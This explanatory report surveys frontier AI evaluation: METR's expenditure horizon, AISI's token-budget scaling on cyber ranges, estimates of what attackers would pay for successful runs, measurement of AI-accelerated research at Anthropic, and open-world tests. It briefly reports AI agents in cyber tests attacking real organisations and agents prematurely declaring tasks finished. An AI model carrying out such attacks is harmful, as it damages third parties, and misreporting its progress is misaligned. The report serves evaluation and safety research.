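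METR has also tried a measure that does not need ever longer tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the amount of money at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper choice until spending reaches that amount, after which the human is.

METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to work out that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

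This test would not saturate as soon as models could complete it, because any further gain in speed counts. However, it covers only one problem, whose result is easy to check, so it does not answer the objection about judgement. The human cost is also very uncertain, and METR can find the point where the agent's cost crosses it only if the agent is allowed to spend enough to get there.

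## How much computing a test run is allowed

METR let each agent spend up to $10,000 on the NanoGPT speedrun. AISI stops models on its short cyber tasks after 2.5 million tokens, which cost a dollar or two at current prices. If a model reaches that limit without solving the task, evaluators cannot tell whether it would have succeeded with more tokens. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported how much results changed when the institute raised such limits.

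### Scores at larger budgets

Much of the evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Its main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks: TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro (software), FrontierMath (mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge in many subjects) and HealthBench (medicine). AISI added earlier results from its cyber puzzles and from The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, bringing the total to seven benchmarks and 12 models.

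The limits ranged from 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. When a run on the public benchmarks became too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers. AISI recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, so one long run also gives a result for every smaller budget. METR (2026) points out that this works only if the model would have acted the same way under the smaller limit. With less to spend, the model might plan differently, as a person would with a day to finish a job instead of a week.

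Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%. About 8% of the cyber puzzles needed more than 10 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

The 25% figure is a poor measure of what current software tests miss, because published evaluations already allow up to about 7 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Going beyond those limits raised scores by only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points respectively. The cyber results are more worrying, because all ten models that AISI tested on the puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens.

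Even in security work, spending more on a run does not always improve the result. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on the Cybench puzzles rose with the budget, but unevenly. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score and cost less than some runs that scored lower.

### From hours of human work to tokens

AISI also compared the tokens a task requires with the time a skilled human needs for it. It used 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber puzzles, and took the cheapest successful run by any model on each. The relationship is roughly a power law:

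N(t) = N₁ × t^b

Here t is the task length in hours, N(t) is the number of tokens, N₁ is the number for a one-hour task, and b is the exponent. AISI puts b at roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens.

AISI says an hour-long task takes "millions" of tokens. If N₁ is 2 million, the formula gives 16 to 40 million for The Last Ones, which would take an expert 20 hours. That fits the observed minimum of 30 million reasonably well.

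The dollar cost of a run's tokens depends on how many are reread, because an agent rereads its history at every step and developers charge much less for text the model has already processed. MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of new input and $20 per million tokens of output. Anthropic charges a quarter more than the normal input price, or $5 per million, to store text, and $0.20 per million to reread it. Suppose 95% of the tokens in a run are rereading, 4% are new input that gets stored, and 1% are output. A million tokens then cost 0.95 × $0.20 + 0.04 × $5 + 0.01 × $20, or about $0.59.

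| Human working time | Tokens for the cheapest success | Cost at $0.59 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 million | $1.20 |
| 8 hours (a day) | 9 to 16 million | $5 to $9 |
| 40 hours (a week) | 26 to 80 million | $16 to $47 |

At $150 an hour, a skilled person would cost $6,000 for the week.

These budgets are minimums because AISI fitted the power law to the successes that used the fewest tokens. Reliable success takes more tokens. AISI estimates that the best models can solve puzzles about two hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and puzzles about 14 hours long at the same rate with 50 million. That is 20 times the tokens for seven times the length, which implies an exponent of about 1.5. Extrapolating to a 40-hour task with that exponent gives about 250 million tokens, or $150.

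AISI's own examples are higher still. It says a minute-long task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. This is hard to reconcile with its exponent. If b is no more than 1, a 40-hour task should take at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, but the examples imply about a thousand times as many. Perhaps they describe typical runs, or are only rough orders of magnitude. Even 2 billion tokens, though, would cost about $1,200 at the price above, a fifth of what the person would cost.

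Other estimates of the exponent vary. *Think Fast* (2026) found that a tenfold longer time horizon was associated with about 15 times as many reasoning tokens, an exponent of about 1.2. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found exponents mostly below 1 on a set of mathematical programming problems, where poor reliability limited the models more than the amount of computing each success took.

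The time a human needs for a single task is also a poor guide to how many tokens an AI agent will use on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined 500 software tasks that experts had rated for difficulty. On about 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour, agents used fewer tokens than they did on the average task rated at under 15 minutes. Evaluators who base token limits on task length should therefore leave a wide margin.

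### What evaluators pay

Early estimates made long runs look far more expensive. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) put one attempt at The Last Ones by Claude Mythos Preview at $12,500. According to *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026), Breunig priced all 100 million tokens as output. Crosley reports that when AISI priced runs of that length in July, they cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Mythos Preview had a higher price per token, but most of the difference arises because rereading tokens costs much less than generating them.

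The expense comes mainly from repetition. Testing five models on twenty week-long tasks, with ten attempts at each task, would take 1,000 runs. At $150 per run, the total would be $150,000, not including the cost of building the tasks.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. The reduction would be smaller on a cyber range that evaluators run only ten times. Stopping early is risky when success is rare, because a single success may be what the evaluators are looking for. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

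### Checking the work

Extra tokens help most when a model can tell whether an attempt has worked. AISI tested the value of this feedback by telling models in half the runs whether each submitted answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, further submissions added 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without it. The difference may be smaller there because models can already test code themselves.

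Even the gains without feedback are inflated, because *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counts a run as successful if any of its answers was right, whether or not the model would have chosen that answer. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The effect was largest on HealthBench, where models sometimes found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

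HealthBench also shows that a plateau can understate what models can do. Longer runs barely improved the models' answers, but splitting the same budget into ten separate runs raised the share of cases with at least one above-median answer from 50% to 78%. However, a patient given all ten answers would not know which one to trust.

Someone with ten protocols for making a virus, each of which takes two weeks to test in a laboratory, needs 20 weeks to test them one after another, however many tokens they buy. A model attacking a test server, by contrast, might try ten exploits in a few minutes. For biological threats, a larger token budget therefore probably adds less than more laboratory time or better communication between user and model. Releasing a weapon may give no feedback until it is too late to correct a mistake.

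Some biological tests may still need large budgets. A model can use software to check some parts of the work, such as a DNA design, and extra tokens may help considerably there. HealthBench is also only one medical benchmark, and its plateau could partly reflect the automatic grader or the software around the models.

Long tasks need feedback along the way as well as at the end. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents, reports that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside evidence, and that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer. If the only feedback on a week-long attack is that it failed, the model may be unable to identify which step to change.

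### Why fixed budgets understate newer models

Older models often stop improving well before they run out of tokens. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models generally continued to improve. The later models gained mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving them more consistently. A low token limit therefore understates a new model's ability more than an old one's, and can make the weaker of two models score higher.

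In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. A hypothetical older model that starts at 8% and gains one point per doubling would look better at 2 million tokens, but at 50 million it would succeed about 13% of the time, compared with 30% for the newer model.

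The limit also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's 80% time horizon on the cyber puzzles from about 40 minutes to four hours. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the time horizon doubles every 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and every 67 to 91 days at the lower one. At the midpoints of those ranges, the time horizon would grow about 280-fold in a year at the higher limit and 25-fold at the lower one.

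Neither rate seems reliable enough to extrapolate that far. The 14-hour estimate for the best models at 50 million tokens is longer than any task in the suite AISI described earlier in the year. Until evaluators can build longer tasks, they must choose between a low token limit that understates models' ability and a high one that makes the tasks too easy.

Splitting the computing budget into ten separate runs generally helped newer models less than older ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

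### Curves in place of single scores

AISI recommends reporting a curve that shows the score at each computing budget, and comparing models over the same range of budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The curve also indicates what attackers could do with a little money or a lot.

A flat curve is harder to interpret, because a time limit or poor summaries of earlier work can also stop a model from improving. But diminishing returns are common. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, found a plateau in every release period it examined. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents' solutions kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but that past a certain budget, a long run improved them no faster than repeated independent attempts. Past that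 budget, an evaluator could save calendar time by running independent attempts in parallel, unless the newest models need the longer run.

AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. Irregular has proposed using the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The cost per success is high when runs are too short to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget where it is lowest. That budget suits a criminal who wants many cheap break-ins better than a government that would pay heavily for one, so a test for government attackers should use a larger budget.

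### What an actor would pay

METR's expenditure horizon could also be used to set a test's computing budget. METR designed it for AI research, but the same comparison between using a model and hiring a person can show how much an attacker might spend on the model before hiring became the better choice.

The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an AI agent does at least as well as a human spending the same amount. Opus 4.8's horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun is $3,300. METR estimates that each 1% gain in speed costs $2,500 in human work, so this horizon corresponds to a gain of about 1.3%.

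METR (2026) gave each agent 32 specialised chips and up to five days. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the cost came from experiments on the chips rather than from tokens. A test of AI research ability therefore needs a budget for experiments as well as tokens. METR also had to prompt agents to continue, because they often declared themselves finished too early. Some of the agents' gains would not have been useful, since the competition's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

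The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% gain costs a human $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. A tenfold difference in the assumed cost changes the horizon by a factor of 120, so the method gives only a rough scale for a budget.

For The Last Ones, twenty hours of expert work at $150 an hour would cost $3,000, enough to pay for about 35 model runs at $85 each. Suppose a model succeeds in 3% of independent runs. An evaluator who tries ten times has a 74% chance of seeing no successes (0.97¹⁰), but someone who pays for 35 runs has a 66% chance of at least one (1 − 0.97³⁵). The evaluator's ten failures would therefore be poor grounds for reassurance, at least for an undefended network.

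The price of an expert is not a firm upper limit on spending. An attacker who cannot find a willing expert may pay much more for a model's help. One who can easily hire experts should switch to them as soon as the next dollar buys more from a person than from the model, which happens before the expenditure horizon. The method also fails if the model is the better choice at every budget, because the two curves never cross. METR suggests evaluators could still compare what humans and models spend to reach the same score.

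### Unlimited budgets and falling costs

Critics can reasonably object that no real attacker has an unlimited budget. METR quotes a paper by Kapoor and colleagues reporting that the success rate of AlphaCode, an early system for solving programming problems, rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. An attacker can benefit from a million tries only if checking each one takes few resources and does not alert a defender.

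Ord, a philosopher who has written on AI and computing costs, warns that if costs grow faster than time horizons, part of the apparent progress comes from rising spending, and the newest agents become less competitive with human workers.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested this explanation with METR's data. It found that the cost of a successful run relative to human labour had not risen across successive frontier models. When Redwood capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon still doubled about every three months. Redwood's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that longer tasks take more tokens, much as they take people more hours. For a 40-hour task at $150 an hour, 1/32 of the human cost is about $188, slightly more than the $150 estimated above for reliable success. Many real attackers could therefore easily afford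 large token budgets.

The cost of a run also falls over time. With the mix of tokens assumed earlier, a run on Claude Opus 5 costs about $0.98 per million tokens, and the newer Opus 5.5 is about 40% cheaper. In early April, only one model could finish The Last Ones. Crosley reports that by 23 July, four publicly released closed models and one open-weight model (which anyone can download) had finished it. He estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on an open-weight model costs $46. If only a wealthy attacker can afford a successful run today, a much poorer one may therefore be able to afford it within months.

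The reply is weaker for the most advanced abilities, because the best available performance still requires higher spending even as older abilities become cheap. Developers could handle both cases by publishing the cost of each success and updating it as prices change.

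## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

Falling prices give poorer attackers access to existing AI abilities. New abilities could also arrive sooner if AI models help develop their successors. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that fully automating this research might increase the risk of people losing control over AI systems.

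Testing takes time, however fast the models improve. Hong and colleagues published their result about eight months after the first session of their laboratory trial. If models improve twice as fast, they improve as much in those eight months as they used to in sixteen. Faster improvement also leaves developers less time after an early warning to build safeguards before the danger arrives.

Whether AI speeds up AI research is harder to measure than whether it can carry out a cyber attack. An evaluator can test whether a model can break into a simulated network, but the pace of AI research depends on a company's staff, chips and data as well as its models.

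### From faster tasks to faster research

Suppose AI does a share s of the work on a research project, and does it k times faster than people did. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate the gain from speeding up part of a program. The share s is based on the time the work took before AI helped.

If a project would take 100 days without AI, half of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 days, a speed-up of 1.8. Even if the coding took no time, the other 50 days would remain, limiting the speed-up to 2. If AI instead made 80 of the 100 days' work ten times faster, the project would take 28 days, a speed-up of 3.6. Once AI is already fast at some tasks, using it for more of the work helps much more than making it even faster at the same tasks.

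The formula assumes a fixed list of jobs done one after another. Real teams can run jobs in parallel, or try experiments that would have taken too much effort to code by hand. They also have to check the AI's output, which adds work that was not on the list.

### When the loop sustains itself

Amdahl's law gives the gain from AI at one level of ability. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in the models must speed up research enough to bring about the next one.

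In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this feedback would have to be for AI by itself to make progress accelerate, with the number of researchers and the amount of training compute held fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They chose this narrower question because "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI improving AI, can mean anything from slight feedback to full automation, as two of them explain in a note for METR (2026).

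In their model, research effort produces more efficient algorithms, which need less computing to reach a given level of ability. Better algorithms make more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. The loop sustains itself if:

r × e × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, a ratio of percentage changes. The return to research, r, is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Similarly, c is the percentage gain in capability from 1% better algorithms, and e is the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more capability. Cunningham and colleagues put capability on an exponential scale, so e is also roughly the proportional increase in research productivity from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

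They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and c at 6.5. The condition then requires e to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. That gives a product of about 0.6, which is below 1, so the loop does not yet sustain itself.

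Even at a product of 0.6, feedback could more than double the pace of progress, as long as the company kept adding researchers and chips. If the company adds 1% to its research effort, its algorithms eventually improve by 1%. The better models add another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. The feedback would be self-sustaining only at a product of 1 or more, because the additions would then stop shrinking.

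The estimate depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research that finds algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. With that figure, r is about 2.1 and the required gain in productivity falls to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing ninefold a year while efficiency triples, r is only 0.5 and the required gain rises to 31%. In the METR note, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose", which seems fair.

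All three elasticities can also change, so even fully automated research need not keep accelerating forever. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI proposes experiments faster than the company can run them, each further gain in ability adds less to research effort. AI may also help with only some algorithms. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, so rapid progress on such software would soon end.

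The calibration leaves out a feedback loop that could push the other way, in which better models earn a company more money to buy chips for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues exclude this loop partly because it works more slowly.

To tell whether the condition holds, evaluators need measurements taken inside the company over time, because a single test of research ability measures only what one model can do on one date. The condition depends on e, the change in the company's research productivity as models improve, and on r, which depends on how hard the remaining ideas are to find. A model might finish a test task ten times faster than a person while a shortage of chips holds up the company's research.

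### How Anthropic's method changed

Anthropic started with short research-engineering tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 saturated them in February 2026, the company relied on a survey of 16 employees. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the company's way of judging such questions was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for Claude Opus 5.

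In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the danger from automated research was low. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also noted that the report relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see, including Anthropic's own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

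METR's most important objection was that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it. Anthropic's threshold at the time was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. But if AI did 60% of everyone's work ten times faster, research would move 2.2 times as fast (1/(0.4 + 0.06)) without the company replacing anybody. The later threshold, two years of progress in one year, avoids this problem because it is defined by the pace of research.

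Task tests still had some use under the new threshold. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of recent system cards, including the one for Claude Mythos Preview, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Nobody knows how to convert these mixed results into a rate of progress. By August, Anthropic's best task-based research tests had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before.

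In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers and did not cross the threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the August report gave Anthropic's view that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

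The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

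Anthropic added another measure in September, the R&D Automation Index, which tracks the share of its AI research work that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The index doesn't measure how fast the company's research advances. If Claude sped up only the 26% it led, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), even if that part took no time. Claude also helps with the other 74%, so the index probably misses much of Claude's effect.

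### METR's assessment

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents.

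The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year.

Based on all its evidence, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The blogger thezvi, who quotes this conclusion, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

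Attributing the acceleration to AI was harder. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. People still run the research and mostly use AI as an assistant, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

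METR had to let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that this evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it.

### Why the estimates differ

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, six weeks before METR's assessment. According to thezvi, its system card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. This is consistent with METR's estimate of 1.9, whose interval also starts at 1.5. But taking 1.5 as the best estimate would imply six months less progress per year than METR's broader judgement of a doubling.

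Some of the difference is probably due to which models the estimates included. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and METR explained that its estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. The last finished too late, or almost too late, to be included in the system card, which was published in September.

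These newer models also affect whether the acceleration looks sustained. thezvi notes that results from released models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. For example, if an index normally gains 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 9, that year's progress looks 1.9 times as fast as usual, but the next year's gain falls back to 10 points. Continued fast gains in the newer models make this explanation less likely, but outsiders can't test those models.

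METR also reviewed the August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

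Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that thezvi quotes. She thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's figures do not quite establish this if the threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without that help would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore speeds up progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7, rather than 2.

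But AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers in the earlier period. If it made progress 25% faster then, progress without AI would have been 0.8 times the measured rate. Adding the 0.2 from other causes gives a present rate without AI of 1, which makes AI's contribution a factor of 2. Whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of 2 therefore depends on the choice of baseline, which benchmark scores alone cannot determine. A company in this position would do better to act as though it had crossed the threshold.

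### Doubts about the doubling

METR acknowledges that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it consists of tasks whose results are easy to check. In METR's own tests later that month, models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this difference in their model, where "narrow" abilities such as optimising code accelerate while broader ones do not.

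This objection is serious if the figure is used to forecast progress in AI generally, but it matters less for threat models in which the AI can also check its own results. Anthropic's models could be improving quickly at finding software flaws, for example, without getting much better at guiding a novice through laboratory work.

The figure also depends on how METR does the calculation. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, and an estimate of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains and make the 1.9 less reliable. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would be a reason to distrust the 1.4 instead. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually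 slow, so that a return to normal would look like acceleration.

All of these estimates are above 1. An evaluator could almost ignore a speedup of 1.1, but at 2.9 the eight months of the laboratory trial would correspond to nearly two years of earlier progress.

#### What employees report

Employees' estimates are much higher. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence. A commenter in the forum thread *wunan's shortform* dismisses even a reported doubling of productivity, citing METR's finding that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

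Under Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain for individuals can be consistent with a doubling for the company. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster, research as a whole goes twice as fast. The rest of the work might consist of waiting for experiments or deciding what to try. If AI made the same 55% only six times faster, research would still go 1.8 times as fast, so doubling the individual gain from 6 to 12 adds little. The high numbers in the polls are therefore no reason to reject METR's lower one, though the polls may still be inaccurate.

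Like asking people, counting output can give a misleading measure of how much AI speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But AI may write longer programs than people would, and much of the code may do nothing to improve models.

#### OpenAI's results on real research tasks

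OpenAI's internal data suggest a smaller effect from handing over whole tasks. Its agents succeeded on 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours in October. At that rate, a researcher who gives an agent a six-hour task, spends an hour checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed would take 4.9 hours on average (1 + 0.65 × 6), a speed-up of only 1.2. At the 79% success rate for monitoring training runs, the same calculation gives a speed-up of 2.7. Naam's argument that benchmarks exaggerate real research ability is therefore relevant to Anthropic's index too.

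However, METR found that most of the acceleration at Anthropic comes from people working alongside AI. A researcher who corrects an agent midway may save hours on a task the agent would have failed alone. OpenAI's figures also describe its own models rather than Anthropic's, and those models have been improving quickly.

OpenAI's spending suggests that its researchers, or their managers, find the agents valuable. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. If a skilled person's time costs $150 an hour, the agents would have to save about four hours a day to be worth that much. But a company can overspend on a promising tool, and running its own models may cost OpenAI less than the chart implies.

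#### Bottlenecks

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing or data would seriously obstruct progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this because its understanding of the limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information. Finding no evidence after 11 weeks with Anthropic's data is some reason to doubt that such limits are close, but a bottleneck may appear only once research is fast enough. In the example where AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster, making that part infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up only from 2 to 2.2.

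Some forecasts rely too heavily on the assumption that companies will hand over the last and probably hardest parts of research to AI about as readily as the first. One extrapolation that makes this assumption, quoted by thezvi, has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research close to full automation by the end of that year. It could still turn out to be right.

METR says its estimate could also be too low as a guide to the future, because automating more research tasks may speed up progress further. According to KSL, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

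#### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

McCandlish also defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help other developers go faster. He promised a report in the coming weeks on Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands relative to its safety policy.

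The concern about helping competitors is reasonable, since publishing a working method for speeding up AI research could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. But it applies less to aggregate figures. Cunningham and colleagues list some that they think companies could share, such as how research spending divides between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produced. These would help outsiders estimate the strength of the feedback loop without revealing which algorithms had improved.

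A company could run a better experiment by randomly giving some research teams more staff or computing and comparing their progress, though Cunningham and colleagues recognise that this would be expensive. AI agents could stand in for the extra staff at a lower cost. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both, but this would again rely on people's estimates of their own productivity.

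## Tests in live settings and the 2026 breaches

Evaluators who study a company's own research can see AI at work in real conditions, but few outsiders get that access. Outsiders can instead give a model a job in the outside world and follow what happens. In May 2026, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued for such tests in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. An open-world evaluation is a long task in a real or near-real setting, which evaluators run a few times and judge by reading the record closely. Two months later, AI agents in cyber tests attacked real organisations, which showed that connecting a test to the outside world can be dangerous.

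### Why benchmarks err in both directions

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, usually scored automatically. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate a model's ability because developers can train for any task precise enough to score automatically. Training tasks increasingly resemble benchmark tasks, and test questions often leak into training data. A model also scores better on multiple-choice medical questions if it always guesses, but a doctor would be better served by a model that admits when it doesn't know. Benchmarks leave out the vague instructions and unexpected obstacles of real work.

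The same benchmarks can understate ability when an agent fails for incidental reasons, such as a website's CAPTCHA or limit on requests. An evaluator could clear such an obstacle in a minute, but couldn't do so for hundreds of runs. Long attempts are also too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on the experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler. Benchmarks also measure average performance, while an early warning depends on the best a model can do with ample resources.

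This second group of errors seems more important for dangerous-capability tests. A criminal using a model would solve the website's puzzle himself, so a test that counts the puzzle as a failure understates the threat.

Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to distinguish open-world evaluations from benchmarks.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Isolated test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
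| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks, with many steps that depend on one another |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Also to clear incidental obstacles |
| Method of evaluation | One overall score | Close reading of what the agent did |

No single dimension determines whether an evaluation counts as open-world. The compiler experiment counts even though it ran in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), because it was one long task with human help and a detailed review. AISI's cyber ranges fall somewhere in the middle, since they have a few long tasks inside a simulated network.

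### An app in Apple's store

For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Evaluators already knew that models could write code, so the experiment mainly tested the rest of the process. The agent had to obtain certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass a review it did not control.

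The agent took about 45 minutes to write and submit a breathing-exercise app, which Apple approved ten days later. People intervened five times. Four of these interventions were unavoidable because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was needed only because the agent had lost track of login details it already had.

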